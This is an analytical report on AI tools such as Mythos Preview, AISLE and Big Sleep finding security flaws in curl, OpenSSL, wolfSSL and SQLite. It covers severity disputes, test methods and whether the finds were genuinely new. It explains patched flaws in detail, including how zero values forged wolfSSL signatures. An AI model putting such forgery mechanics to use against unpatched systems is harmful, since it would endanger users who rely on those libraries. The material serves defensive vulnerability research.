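Curl's developers received the first accurate report that appeared to come from an AI tool on 11 August 2025, according to *A new breed of analyzers* by Stenberg (2025), curl's founder and lead developer. Google's Big Sleep had found the flaw, which became CVE-2025-9086. In September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers reported an error in curl's code for FTP transfers with a Kerberos login. The error was real, but attackers could not reach it because the feature was broken for other reasons. The developers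 removed the feature.

Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI-based code analyser. Two more lists followed, with 47 and 158 entries. Stanislav Fort of AISLE reported a vulnerability that the developers confirmed, and sent about 20 further suspected problems. The total came to more than 400.

Rogers's first list led to about 50 fixes. The other items on it were false positives, points on which the developers disagreed, or minor issues they did not think worth changing. Most of the problems were ordinary bugs, such as mixed-up variables and small memory leaks, but finding some of them required knowledge of a protocol. In Telnet, an old protocol for remote logins, a byte with the value 255 introduces a command, so a program has to double that byte when it occurs in ordinary data. curl did not, so the other computer could mistake data for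 a command. In TFTP, a simple protocol for transferring files, curl accepted packets from any sender during a transfer, which would have let an outsider insert content. A fuzzer would normally miss both errors.

Stenberg thinks coverage was one of the main reasons for the long lists. A conventional analyser needs a working build of the program, and any one build contains only the code for one operating system and one selection of libraries. ZeroPath doesn't need a build, so it reads all the source code, including parts that hardly any other tool had examined.

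AISLE (2026) reports 24 code changes and five CVEs from its own work in this period. curl's developers have used AISLE's tool themselves since February 2026. By May, scans with AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl. Stenberg estimates that a dozen or more of the findings became CVEs.

### The Mythos Preview scan

The developers received the Mythos Preview results on 6 May 2026. The Linux Foundation had offered Stenberg access to the model, but after weeks of delay someone who already had access ran the scan for him. The results listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities".

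Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team spent several hours on the five findings and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the team considered the other "just a bug". The model also listed about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities. These were well explained, with barely any false positives.

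Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. He added that curl is only one codebase and that the model might do better on others. He also considers AI analysers in general far better at finding flaws than conventional ones.

### Why the scan found so little

Mythos Preview may have found only one vulnerability in curl because there was little left to find. Other AI tools had already removed hundreds of bugs, and the easier ones tend to be found first. Mythos Preview's notes also list several defences in the code, such as limits on buffer sizes and on every number that curl reads from text. In *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, the Swedish news site etn.se asked Stenberg why the model had found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser Firefox and only one in curl. He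 said he didn't know enough to explain it. The site suggested that Firefox is much larger, and that its developers may have run many more scans.

But curl still had plenty of flaws. Its next release, on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. The previous record for one release was 11, set in 2016 after a professional audit. People using AI tools reported most of the 18, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek*. The next two releases, in September and October, brought the number of fixed vulnerabilities to 49, including the one from Mythos Preview. In all the years before, curl had published 188. Stenberg explains in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the developers took a month off from vulnerability reports in July.

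One of the June flaws, CVE-2026-8932, had been in the code since March 2001, so the Mythos Preview scan must have missed it. libcurl can reuse an open connection for a later transfer if the settings match. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932* explains that this check left out some client certificate settings, in particular those for the private key. A program that switched to a different key could therefore continue on a connection opened with the old one. The scan also reported no memory errors, although the June release fixed three that AISLE had found.

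Careful development therefore explains the low severity of curl's flaws better than it explains why Mythos Preview found so few. Stenberg made a similar point when people attributed the result to curl being among the most scrutinised code in the world. He credited decades of work for its quality but said security problems remained, and he already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the June release.

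Alternatively, the tool may have been weak. AISLE (2026) found six of the 18 June flaws, and by its count researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, AISLE then sent 29 reports, and six of them became CVEs within days, all of low severity. AISLE had a commercial interest in publicising this result, but Stenberg had announced the other tools' empty lists beforehand, and curl's developers decided which of AISLE's findings counted.

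These comparisons show that the searches missed flaws, but not whether the cause was the model or the way people used it. Anthropic ran its scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD. The May search of curl was a single scan, in which agents read files in parallel and the model checked each finding by rereading the source. The description of the method mentions no tests on the running program. A thousand runs on curl might have found much more.

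### A serious flaw in HTTP/2 uploads

On 15 September, three weeks after AISLE's six findings, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much more serious flaw, CVE-2026-92392, to curl's developers. She had found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new service for scanning open-source projects. It was the first flaw curl had rated High since October 2023. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) counts only two other High-rated flaws since 2021.

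HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that carries web pages, can run several transfers over one connection, and libcurl keeps a record in memory for each. If a server broke off an upload in a certain way, libcurl ended the transfer but kept a pointer to its record. The program using libcurl then released the record, as it should. When libcurl later cleaned up, it followed the old pointer into memory that could by then contain data from the server. In the worst case, that data determined what code ran next, giving the server control of the program.

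In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) considers a successful attack unlikely. The victim has to upload a file of roughly the right size to a malicious server with a valid certificate. The attacker also needs a particular arrangement of memory, which differs between operating systems, library versions and programs. A crash is the most likely result, so the developers rated the flaw High rather than Critical. They confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

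This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's tools are simply weak on curl. But it doesn't vindicate the May scan, because Anthropic has not said which model OSS Scanner uses, and the service may search quite differently from that scan.

### How strictly curl judges

The last possible explanation for the result in May, that curl's developers are strict, can account for only a small part of the gap between May and June. They rejected four of the five findings in May, but even if they had accepted all five, the total would have been far below the 18 flaws that the same team accepted and that were fixed in June.

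Strictness has a clearer effect on severity ratings. AISLE found CVE-2026-8926, a flaw in how curl reads a file where users store passwords for different sites. If a user gave curl a login name without a password, and the file had no entry for that name, curl could send another user's password for the same site. curl's developers rated this Low, according to OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8926* lists two CVSS scores, 4.8 from Red Hat and 9.1 from the public CVE database. The higher score is based on the attack being easy and needing no action by a user. The lower score fits better, because the flaw appears only when someone runs curl with a particular kind of address and a particular password file.

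By November, the developers had openly become stricter. They had enrolled curl in OSS Scanner at the end of October, and on 5 November they received 45 findings labelled as vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the team made of them:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
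| Completely wrong | 1 |

The finding that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. Although the acceptance rate was only 11%, 41 of the 45 findings pointed to a real problem. The scanner's main weakness was distinguishing vulnerabilities from plain bugs. Plain bugs made up 80% of its findings, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in 2026.

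Some of this difference comes from the new standard. The developers now treat far-fetched problems as bugs rather than vulnerabilities, where previously they might have rated them Low. They accepted one finding in five in May and one in nine in November, but this drop is not evidence that Anthropic's tools had become less accurate, because the numbers are small and the standard was stricter in November.

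## Flaws found in cryptographic libraries: OpenSSL and wolfSSL

A cryptographic library encrypts data and checks who sent it. Much of its code reads complicated messages and files from untrusted sources, so it can contain the same kinds of memory errors as curl or FreeBSD. It can also produce a wrong result without crashing, for example by accepting a forged signature. Most of the flaws AISLE found in OpenSSL were memory errors, while two serious flaws that Anthropic's models found in wolfSSL, a smaller library common in embedded devices, caused wrong results.

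### AISLE's findings in OpenSSL

AISLE, whose tool also found flaws in curl, started searching OpenSSL for vulnerabilities in August 2025. AISLE reports that the tool found three between 9 and 16 August, and OpenSSL published them on 30 September. OpenSSL's January 2026 release fixed twelve flaws, and OpenSSL credited AISLE with finding all of them. According to AISLE, AI discovered these flaws and the company's researchers validated them. In April, OpenSSL credited AISLE with finding five of seven flaws.

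Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* gives AISLE's September result as three out of four flaws, but that release fixed only three, all found by AISLE. Alexandr Sosedkin of Red Hat found the fourth, which OpenSSL published in May 2025. A copy-and-paste error had made a command-line option mark a certificate as trusted when the user wanted to reject it. AISLE had originally counted all OpenSSL flaws with a 2025 CVE number, including this one.

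The table uses OpenSSL's own lists, mainly *Vulnerabilities 3.5*. The table's figures from June 2026 on are minimums because they may omit flaws that affected only other versions. OpenSSL lists affected versions rather than the age of the faulty code, so the fourth column counts flaws already in version 1.1.1 (2018) or 1.0.2 (2015).

| Published | Credited to AISLE | Severity of AISLE's flaws | In 1.1.1 or 1.0.2 | Fix written or co-written by AISLE |
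|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 of 3 | 2 Moderate, 1 Low | 1 | 3 |
| January 2026 | 12 of 12 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low | 7 | 5 |
| March 2026 | 0 of 1 | – | – | – |
| April 2026 | 5 of 7 | 5 Low | 4 | 2 |
| June 2026 | 2 of 17 | 1 Moderate, 1 Low | 0 | 1 |
| August 2026 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| September 2026 | 1 of 13 | 1 Low | 0 | 0 |
| November 2026 | 0 of 8 | – | – | – |

Twelve of the 20 flaws up to April were therefore in code from 2018 or earlier. Fort dates one of the September flaws back 15 years and three of the January flaws to between 1998 and 2000. Others were new, such as CVE-2026-28386, which affected only version 3.6. That version came out in October 2025, and AISLE reported the flaw the following January.

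Half of the 20 flaws were in code for message and file formats (CMS, PKCS#7, PKCS#12 and timestamps) that an ordinary encrypted web connection does not use. In seven cases, OpenSSL used a field without checking that it was present or had the right type, and the worst result was a crash. This error is easy to recognise, and a tool that reads all the code can look for it even in parts that people rarely read.

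Fort says that AISLE's system also generated fixes for ten of the 20 flaws, and that the maintainers accepted them as they were or with minor changes. For four of the ten, OpenSSL also names authors from outside AISLE. OpenSSL lists Alex Gaynor of Anthropic as a co-author of the fix for CVE-2026-28386, but Fort describes the fix as AISLE's and Anthropic only as a second reporter of the flaw. Developers outside AISLE fixed the two most severe January flaws.

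AISLE reports six more findings that OpenSSL fixed before the faulty code appeared in any release. They have no CVE numbers, so they are not in the table, but catching a flaw this early spares every user an update. OpenSSL's maintainers can also run the tool on proposed code changes. Fort gives two examples of errors it stopped in 2025. One was a double free (releasing the same memory twice) in the code for OCSP, a protocol for checking whether a certificate has been revoked. Another double free in the OCSP code got into version 3.6, and three people reported it in March 2026.

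### An encrypted message that overflowed the stack

AISLE's most serious finding, CVE-2025-15467, affected the code for CMS, a standard format for signed and encrypted messages, including encrypted email. A modern cipher such as AES-GCM encrypts a message and calculates an authentication tag, a short value that the recipient recalculates to check that nobody has altered the message. To do this safely, the cipher needs an initialisation vector (IV), which should be different for each message. The IV is not secret, so the sender includes it in the message.

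According to Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]*, OpenSSL reserved a fixed amount of stack memory for the IV and, when reading a message, copied the IV there without checking that it would fit. An oversized IV therefore overwrote the memory that followed, much as in the FreeBSD flaw.

OpenSSL made the copy before it checked the tag, so the sender did not need a valid key. A malicious message could at least crash the program that opened it, and whether it could also run an attacker's code depended on compiler and operating system protections. OpenSSL rated the flaw High, and Fort cites a CVSS score of 8.8. The flaw was in every version from 3.0 on, but it only mattered to programs that open CMS or PKCS#7 messages from untrusted senders, which a mail gateway might do but most web servers would not.

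### Flaws that several people reported

CVE-2025-11187, the January flaw that OpenSSL rated Moderate, was also a missing length check. PKCS#12 files store private keys and certificates, and a password protects them against changes. With one method of protection, PBMAC1, the file sets the length of the key that OpenSSL derives from the password. OpenSSL reserved 64 bytes for the key but accepted any length. The rating was only Moderate because people rarely open PKCS#12 files from strangers.

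AISLE found all twelve January flaws, including this one, which it reported on 11 September 2025. It sent a second report in November. Hamza, a researcher from Metadust, independently reported the same flaw on 14 October.

The overlap was much greater in April. CVE-2026-28386 could make OpenSSL read up to 15 bytes too many when it used a particular cipher mode on certain processors. AISLE reported it on 6 January, and Gaynor reported it 63 days later. OpenSSL credits six separate parties with finding CVE-2026-28389, a crash caused by a missing field in a CMS message, and names AISLE last. If OpenSSL listed finders in the order of their reports, as it did in its June advisory, AISLE was the last of the six to report it. Four parties found CVE-2026-28390, a similar flaw. AISLE alone found two of the seven April flaws.

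AISLE's share fell sharply after that. OpenSSL published at least 48 flaws from June to November and credited AISLE with three, two of which other people had also found. There were still flaws to find, and OpenSSL published 31 in August, September and November alone, rating all but four of them Low. More people were searching the code, which also gave the maintainers more reports to process. Fort had written in April that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and many smaller teams were looking for flaws in OpenSSL.

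OpenSSL rated two of these 48 flaws High, and neither came from AISLE. In June it published CVE-2026-45447, which it credits to Thai Duong of the security firm Calif, working with Claude and Anthropic's researchers (OpenSSL, 2026). If a signed message contained an empty list of hash algorithms, OpenSSL could free an object that belonged to the program calling it. When the program later used the object, it accessed memory that might already hold other data.

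The other High-rated flaw, CVE-2026-84782, resembles Heartbleed in its effects. It was in DTLS, a version of TLS for connections that can lose packets, where messages sometimes have to be resent. If OpenSSL had paused halfway through sending one message and then had to resend an earlier one, it started reading the earlier message from the point where it had paused in the other, instead of from the beginning. It could then read past the end of that message and send the other side whatever was in memory there, unencrypted. Laurent Gaffie found the flaw, and OpenSSL does not mention any use of AI. The affected versions go back to 1.0.2, so the earlier AI searches had apparently missed it.

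### Flaws that a sanitizer cannot see

Sixteen of AISLE's first 20 flaws involved an invalid memory access, which a sanitizer can detect. By contrast, the seven flaws in the June release that OpenSSL credits to Gaynor, alone or with others, are all logic flaws, in which the library accepts something it should reject or reveals something it should keep secret. None involves an invalid memory access. OpenSSL does not say which tools Gaynor used. Fort thinks Gaynor's earlier report of CVE-2026-28386 probably came from Mythos Preview.

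A flaw that makes a cryptographic library accept forged certificates can be worse than one that crashes a server. Somebody notices a crash, but a program that accepts a forged certificate continues normally, and its user believes the connection is secure.

### wolfSSL: a forged certificate

A certificate connects a website's name with a public key. A certificate authority confirms the connection by signing the certificate with its private key. Browsers and other programs come with a list of authorities they trust. To check a certificate, a program calculates a hash of its contents, which is a short value that changes if the contents change. It then uses the authority's public key to test whether the signature matches that hash.

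wolfSSL did not carry out this check correctly. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* traces the flaw, CVE-2026-5194, through the code:

1. Every certificate states which type of signature it has. wolfSSL used this statement to decide how to calculate the hash, although whoever made the certificate could write anything there.
2. wolfSSL used the type of the authority's key to decide how to verify the signature.
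3. It never checked that the two types matched.
4. If the certificate claimed a signature of the EdDSA family, wolfSSL skipped the hash, because EdDSA does its own hashing. The stored hash length stayed at zero.
5. If the authority's key was for a different algorithm, ECDSA, wolfSSL passed the empty hash to its ECDSA code. This code rejected hashes that were too long but not hashes that were too short, and it read the empty one as the number 0.

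The ECDSA equation shows why this is so serious. A signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. Let *e* be the hash as a number, *Q* the authority's public key and *G* a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The notation [*n*]*P* means the point *P* added to itself *n* times, and x(*P*) is the point's horizontal coordinate. The signature is valid if

*r* = x([*s*⁻¹]([*e*]*G* + [*r*]*Q*))

where the calculations with numbers use remainders modulo the order of the curve. The contents of the certificate enter this equation only through *e*. When *e* is 0, the first term disappears, and what remains contains only the signature and a public key. An attacker can satisfy that without the authority's private key, and the result is equally valid for any certificate.

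An attacker who could redirect someone's connection could therefore impersonate any website to a program that used wolfSSL and trusted at least one authority with an ECDSA key. Anthropic gives DigiCert Global Root G3 as an example. The flaw only affected copies of wolfSSL with the signature algorithms EdDSA or ML-DSA enabled, according to the official description reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026). Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) lists all versions from 3.12.0 up to, but not including, 5.9.1 as affected.

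The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.3, which is critical, and wolfSSL's maintainers also rated it critical. The official description is much milder. It warns of "reduced security" if the attacker also knows the authority's public key, but such keys are public by design.

Anthropic reported the flaw on 26 March 2026, and wolfSSL released a fix on 8 April. Anthropic proposed rejecting any certificate whose signature type did not match the authority's key, and rejecting empty hashes in case another bug produced one. Its patch changed an existing wolfSSL test to expect a signature-type error instead of a parsing error. wolfSSL had apparently tested mismatched types before, but with a certificate that failed for an unrelated reason.

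### wolfSSL: a signature made of two zeros

CVE-2026-5466 involved ECCSI, a signature method in which a person's identity, such as a phone number, takes the place of a certificate. An ECCSI signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*, and a point called PVT. The recipient also needs the message *M*, a public key KPAK that belongs to the authority in charge, and HS, a hash that depends on the signer's identity. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* gives the verification as follows:

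1. HE = hash(HS | *r* | *M*), where the vertical lines mean that the values are joined together
2. *Y* = [HS]PVT + KPAK
3. *J* = [*s*]([HE]*G* + [*r*]*Y*)
4. Accept the signature if x(*J*) = *r*.

The message affects the result through HE, and the signer's identity affects it through HE and *Y*. Step 3 multiplies the expression in brackets, which contains both HE and *Y*, by *s*.

If *s* is 0, *J* is the same for every message and supposed signer, because multiplying any point by 0 gives the point at infinity, the equivalent of zero for points. The point at infinity has no coordinates, but wolfSSL treated its x-coordinate as 0. If *r* was also 0, step 4 compared 0 with 0 and accepted the signature. wolfSSL did check that the signature had the right length and that PVT was a point on the curve, but anyone can choose a valid point. An attacker could therefore forge anyone's signature on any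 message by setting *r* and *s* to 0.

The fix is to require both numbers to be between 1 and *q* − 1, where *q* is the order of *G*, the number of times one has to add *G* to itself to reach the point at infinity. Excluding only 0 is not enough, because multiplying by *q* also gives the point at infinity. Setting *s* to *q*, or to any other multiple of *q*, would therefore have the same effect on *J* as *s* = 0.

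Checking the range of either number would have stopped this forgery. If *s* is 0 but *r* is not, step 4 compares 0 with a nonzero number and fails. If *r* is 0 but *s* is not, the attacker has to produce a point whose x-coordinate is 0, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. wolfSSL now checks both ranges, and it also rejects the signature if *J* is the point at infinity for any other reason.

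wolfSSL already had a range check for ordinary ECDSA signatures, and its developers had simply not included one for ECCSI. This probably made the flaw easier to find, since it shows up when one compares two similar functions. Mythos Preview found it by reading the code, and Anthropic's write-up states that nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program. In this case that hardly matters, because anyone can check the four steps by hand.

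wolfSSL's maintainers rated the flaw High. The CVE record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5466* (2026) gives a score of 7.6 and credits Calif together with Claude and Anthropic's researchers. The certificate flaw was more dangerous, because ECCSI is an optional feature that a developer has to switch on. Anthropic dates the patch to 7 May, but this is probably wrong. The CVE record of 10 April already names 5.9.1 as the first safe version, and the certificate flaw's fix from 8 April is in the same version.

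### Short tags, short keys and empty messages

wolfSSL also accepted truncated authentication tags (CVE-2026-5500), a flaw that Wiz's *CVE-2026-5466* lists as High with a score of 8.7. An attacker can forge a message by guessing its tag, which is far easier when the tag has one byte (256 possible values) instead of 16 (2¹²⁸). Botan, another cryptographic library, had a flaw that let attackers bypass its certificate check (CVE-2026-34580).

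OpenSSL made the same mistake with tags. In CVE-2026-34182, one of the flaws that Gaynor and three others reported, the sender of a CMS message could set the tag length to a single byte and try values until one worked. The sender could also name a cipher that has no tag, and OpenSSL would decrypt the message and report success. A related flaw, CVE-2026-34181, was in PBMAC1, the feature in which overlong keys had caused the stack overflow in January. OpenSSL also accepted keys of a single byte there, so a forged file had a 1 in 256 chance of passing.

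CVE-2026-42770 was a flaw in how OpenSSL implemented Diffie–Hellman, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. Each computer has to check that the number it receives from the other belongs to the right mathematical group. For this check, OpenSSL used a parameter supplied by the other computer instead of its own. An attacker who deliberately supplied a bad parameter could learn a small part of the victim's private key from each exchange and eventually reconstruct all of it. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low severity because few programs use the affected variant of Diffie–Hellman with long-lived keys.

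In all of these OpenSSL cases, and in wolfSSL's certificate flaw, the sender could decide how strictly the library checked the data it received. A person or model reviewing cryptographic code can look for such flaws by tracing where each parameter of a check comes from.

Another recurring problem is empty input. OpenSSL published three such flaws within about five months:

- In June, CVE-2026-45446: with the cipher mode AES-GCM-SIV, OpenSSL calculated the expected tag only when there was some content to decrypt. For an empty message, the expected tag remained all zeros. An attacker could send an all-zero tag together with any data that the sender had meant to authenticate but not encrypt, and OpenSSL would accept it.
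- In August, CVE-2026-75803: two other ciphers could skip the tag check for an empty message if a program used a particular function.
- In November, CVE-2026-88823: a program can supply the data to authenticate in several pieces. With AES-GCM-SIV, an empty piece made OpenSSL forget all the earlier ones, so the tag no longer protected them.

Gaynor found the first flaw, Billy Brumley of the Rochester Institute of Technology found the second, and researchers including Jérémy Jean of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, found the third. OpenSSL rated all three Low because few programs use these functions in the way needed to trigger the flaws. But evidently nobody searched completely for similar flaws after the first was fixed, even in AES-GCM-SIV itself.

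### What can serve as a test when nothing crashes

The most convincing test is a short program that gives the library a forged signature, certificate or message and checks whether the library accepts it. Genuine data can't reveal that a library accepts forgeries, because a function that accepts everything also accepts genuine data. When a certificate authority replaces its main key, for example, the old key has to sign the new certificate. A typo in OpenSSL (CVE-2026-42769) put the new certificate in place of the old one, so the library checked little more than the issuer's name. All legitimate replacements would still have worked, so only a forged one could have exposed the error.

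To write such a forgery, a tester has to work out from the mathematics or the specification what the library should reject, as with the two zeros in ECCSI. This takes more knowledge than fuzzing for crashes, but the result is easy to confirm because the maintainers only have to run the test program and see that the library accepts the forgery.

Some flaws violate a clause of a standard without letting an attacker forge anything. The standard for QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, limits a server to sending an unconfirmed address three times as much data as it has received from there. Without this limit, attackers could give a victim's address as their own and use the server to flood the victim with data. OpenSSL applied the limit when its usual address check was off, but if a datagram contained several packets, it counted the whole datagram once for each packet (CVE-2026-35191). With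 five packets, it could therefore send up to 15 times the amount received. A tester can confirm the flaw by counting the bytes sent and received.

But not every violation of a standard is a vulnerability. CVE-2026-75806 concerned encrypted records that were too short to be valid. OpenSSL treated them as an internal failure and closed the connection with the wrong error message. In TLS this deviates from the standard but is harmless, since any record that fails decryption ends the connection anyway. In DTLS, OpenSSL should have ignored the record, so the same code let an attacker disconnect someone with one forged packet.

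A third option is to give two libraries the same input and compare their answers. If one accepts a signature and the other rejects it, at least one of them is probably wrong. The tester does not need to know the right answer in advance, so this method can try huge numbers of inputs, as in fuzzing. Testers can also compare functions within one library. For example, OpenSSL offers two sets of functions for a cipher mode called AES-OCB. The recommended set used the IV correctly, but the other set ignored it (CVE-2026-45445), so all messages with the same key used the same effective IV. Encrypting a message both ways would have produced different results.

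By contrast, a common test that encrypts a message and then decrypts it could have missed this flaw, because a function that ignores the IV in both directions still recovers the original message. Similarly, a test that signed a file and verified it with the same tool could have missed the flaw in the command-line tool that signed only the first 16 megabytes of a file. The tool accepted its own signatures, but programs that used OpenSSL's library functions to check the whole file rejected them.

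Comparing two libraries doesn't reveal mistakes they share, which are more likely if one copied code from the other. Libraries can also disagree for legitimate reasons, for example because one supports an older format. Someone still has to read the standard to decide which library is at fault.

None of these tests works for timing leaks, where the library gives the right answer but the time it takes depends on a secret. AISLE found one in August 2025 in OpenSSL's code for SM2, a Chinese signature standard, on 64-bit ARM processors (CVE-2025-9231). The only test here is to time many signatures and look for a statistical pattern. AISLE found such a pattern, which proves the leak, but did not try to recover a key over a network, so its evidence doesn't show how useful the leak would be to an attacker. In September 2026, OpenSSL published more timing leaks in SM2, at least two of which also affected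 64-bit ARM.

### A faulty library or a weak algorithm

All of these flaws are errors in library code. They don't weaken ECDSA or ECCSI, because both forgeries worked only where wolfSSL had left out a necessary check. Other libraries that perform the check are safe from these forgeries, and a few extra lines of code and an update fixed wolfSSL.

A weakness in an algorithm affects even a perfect implementation. Comparing two libraries would not reveal it, since both would follow the standard correctly and agree. No library could fix it by adding a missing check, so everyone would have to move to another algorithm, which can take many years. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are mathematical, unlike the flaws in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, though a headline such as "AI breaks encryption" could describe either kind.

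Some flaws arise partly from the cryptographic method and partly from the library's code. RSA encryption often uses an old padding method, which adds bytes in a fixed pattern to a message before encrypting it. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that if a program reveals whether the pattern was correct after decryption, an attacker can send it many altered messages and use the responses to decrypt someone else's message without learning the private key. A careful library can prevent this by hiding whether the pattern was correct, but the method makes mistakes likely.

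CVE-2026-42768, another of Gaynor's findings, is such a mistake. OpenSSL already had a good defence, which returns a plausible but useless key instead of an error when the padding is wrong. Its developers had deliberately switched this defence off for CMS messages in earlier releases. They have now switched it on, and they rated the flaw Low because they know of no program that would give an attacker the necessary answers. As a side effect of the fix, OpenSSL may now pick a useless key and return garbage instead of the message if a program doesn't specify which certificate the message was encrypted for.

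## When a finding is new, and when it is the model's own

In January 2026, AISLE announced twelve OpenSSL flaws, calling them zero-days and crediting its AI system with discovering them. How significant these claims are depends on who already knew about the flaws and how much of the work humans did.

### Unknown to whom?

Finders use "zero-day" in different senses. Fort (2026), in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, means flaws that the maintainers did not know about when AISLE reported them. Carlini and colleagues mean bugs "not previously known to exist", a much stronger condition. Nobody can confirm that a flaw was new to everyone, so the practical test is whether it was new to the maintainers, which they can confirm.

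It still matters whether anyone else knew about the flaw. If attackers did, users were already in danger. If someone had published a description, the model may have learned it in training. An earlier private report means the flaw is not new to the maintainers, but it is little evidence about the ability of whoever finds it next. For example, AISLE had already reported CVE-2026-28386 to OpenSSL, but Fort describes Gaynor's discovery of it as independent. If it was, it is as good a sign of ability as AISLE's, although the flaw was no longer a zero-day.

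### Two flaws in SQLite

Google's Big Sleep agent has found two flaws in the database SQLite that were new in different ways.

The 2024 flaw involved how SQLite numbers a table's columns. SQLite uses −1 for a row's built-in identifier, but one function used the column number to calculate a position in an array without allowing for −1. As a result, a search by row identifier made SQLite write to memory before the start of the array. Google Project Zero, the security team that develops Big Sleep with Google DeepMind, reported the flaw in early October 2024. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

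The SQLite flaw was a zero-day because the developers did not know about it, but it never put users of an official release at risk. That makes it less dramatic than a flaw that has been in released software for years, though before release is the best time to find one. The team called it the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. A general-purpose fuzzer did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time, but the team conceded that a fuzzer built specifically for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective as the agent.

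The 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-6965, was new to the maintainers but apparently not to attackers. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, writes that it was "known only to threat actors" and at risk of being exploited. In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day, but could not tell which flaw it was. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw.

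This finding was not a zero-day under the stronger definition, because somebody already knew about the flaw. It was probably still the more valuable of the two findings for users, because it closed a hole that attackers were about to use. Google declined to name the attackers or describe the clues, so outsiders can't check this account or tell how far the clues had narrowed the search.

### Could the model have remembered the answer?

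A model that finds a known flaw may simply remember reading about it. Carlini and colleagues give this as a reason for testing models on zero-days instead, and they conclude that a model's discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine". Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Nobody knew about the flaw before the model found it.
2. The training data therefore contains no description of it.
3. A model that finds a flaw either remembers a description or works the flaw out from the code.
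4. The model therefore worked it out, which takes real ability.

In practice, step 1 usually rests on the maintainers not having known about the flaw. The argument still holds if attackers knew about it and kept it secret, because their knowledge wouldn't be in the training data. It can fail if public text described the flaw and the maintainers overlooked it or never connected it with their own code. Step 3 also leaves out an intermediate possibility, that the model remembers a similar flaw and recognises it in a new place.

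**Variants of published flaws.** In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described how Claude Opus 4.6 searched for flaws in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. Fuzzing and reading the code revealed no flaws, so the model searched the project's commit history and found a fix that added a missing bounds check to the font-handling code. According to Cyber Security News, it then found another place that called the same function without the check.

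The model found this flaw by reading the earlier fix during the search and working out what it implied, as human researchers often do, rather than by remembering the flaw. This was easier than starting from nothing, because whoever wrote the fix had already identified the error. Google took the same approach in Big Sleep's 2024 search, giving the agent recent changes to SQLite and asking it to find related problems that the developers might have missed. Google Project Zero considered this better suited to the models of the time than an open-ended search, because it starts from a concrete theory.

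**Fixes missing from another branch.** A project usually has a main branch, where development continues, and separate branches for its releases. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw on the main branch but forget to fix it on a release branch. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the security researcher Nisimi calls these cases backport gaps and reports finding thousands. The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and the public record of the change often includes a security advisory number.

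A model that reports such a flaw in the latest release may be repeating the published fix almost word for word. The report is still useful because users of that release remain vulnerable, but the flaw is not a zero-day, and finding it proves little about the model's ability. According to a message archived by Openwall on 20 February 2026, the fix for the Ghostscript flaw was in the public repository while the latest release still dated from September 2025, so anyone who scanned that release could have found the flaw again.

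**The same error in a related project.** Fixes also spread slowly between projects that share code or designs, as the University of California thesis *N-day Vulnerabilities* describes. The FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found closely resembles an earlier one in MIT Kerberos, a login system. In September 2007, a CVE record reproduced by GCVE (2007) described a stack overflow in the svcauth_gss_validate function of Kerberos's RPCSEC_GSS library. FreeBSD's function, svc_rpc_gss_validate, had the same job and the same kind of error. Linux distributions also had a copy of the flaw, which Red Hat's *RHSA 2007:0951* credits the security firm Tenable with discovering.

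Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* dates FreeBSD's faulty code to November 2008, more than a year after the Kerberos flaw became public. An article quoted on the Nexa mailing list traces both flaws to code that Sun Microsystems developed in the 1980s and calls the two fixes nearly identical. It concludes that the model's discovery was "already within its training data".

That goes too far, because the 2007 record does not mention FreeBSD, and for 17 years nobody who could have read it reported the flaw there. The model still had to recognise the error in different code and establish that no other protection stopped an attack. But the case shows that step 2 is weaker than it looks, because Mythos Preview had probably seen descriptions of the Kerberos flaw, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they helped. One could test this by renaming the functions and variables in the old FreeBSD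 code and checking whether the model still finds the flaw as often.

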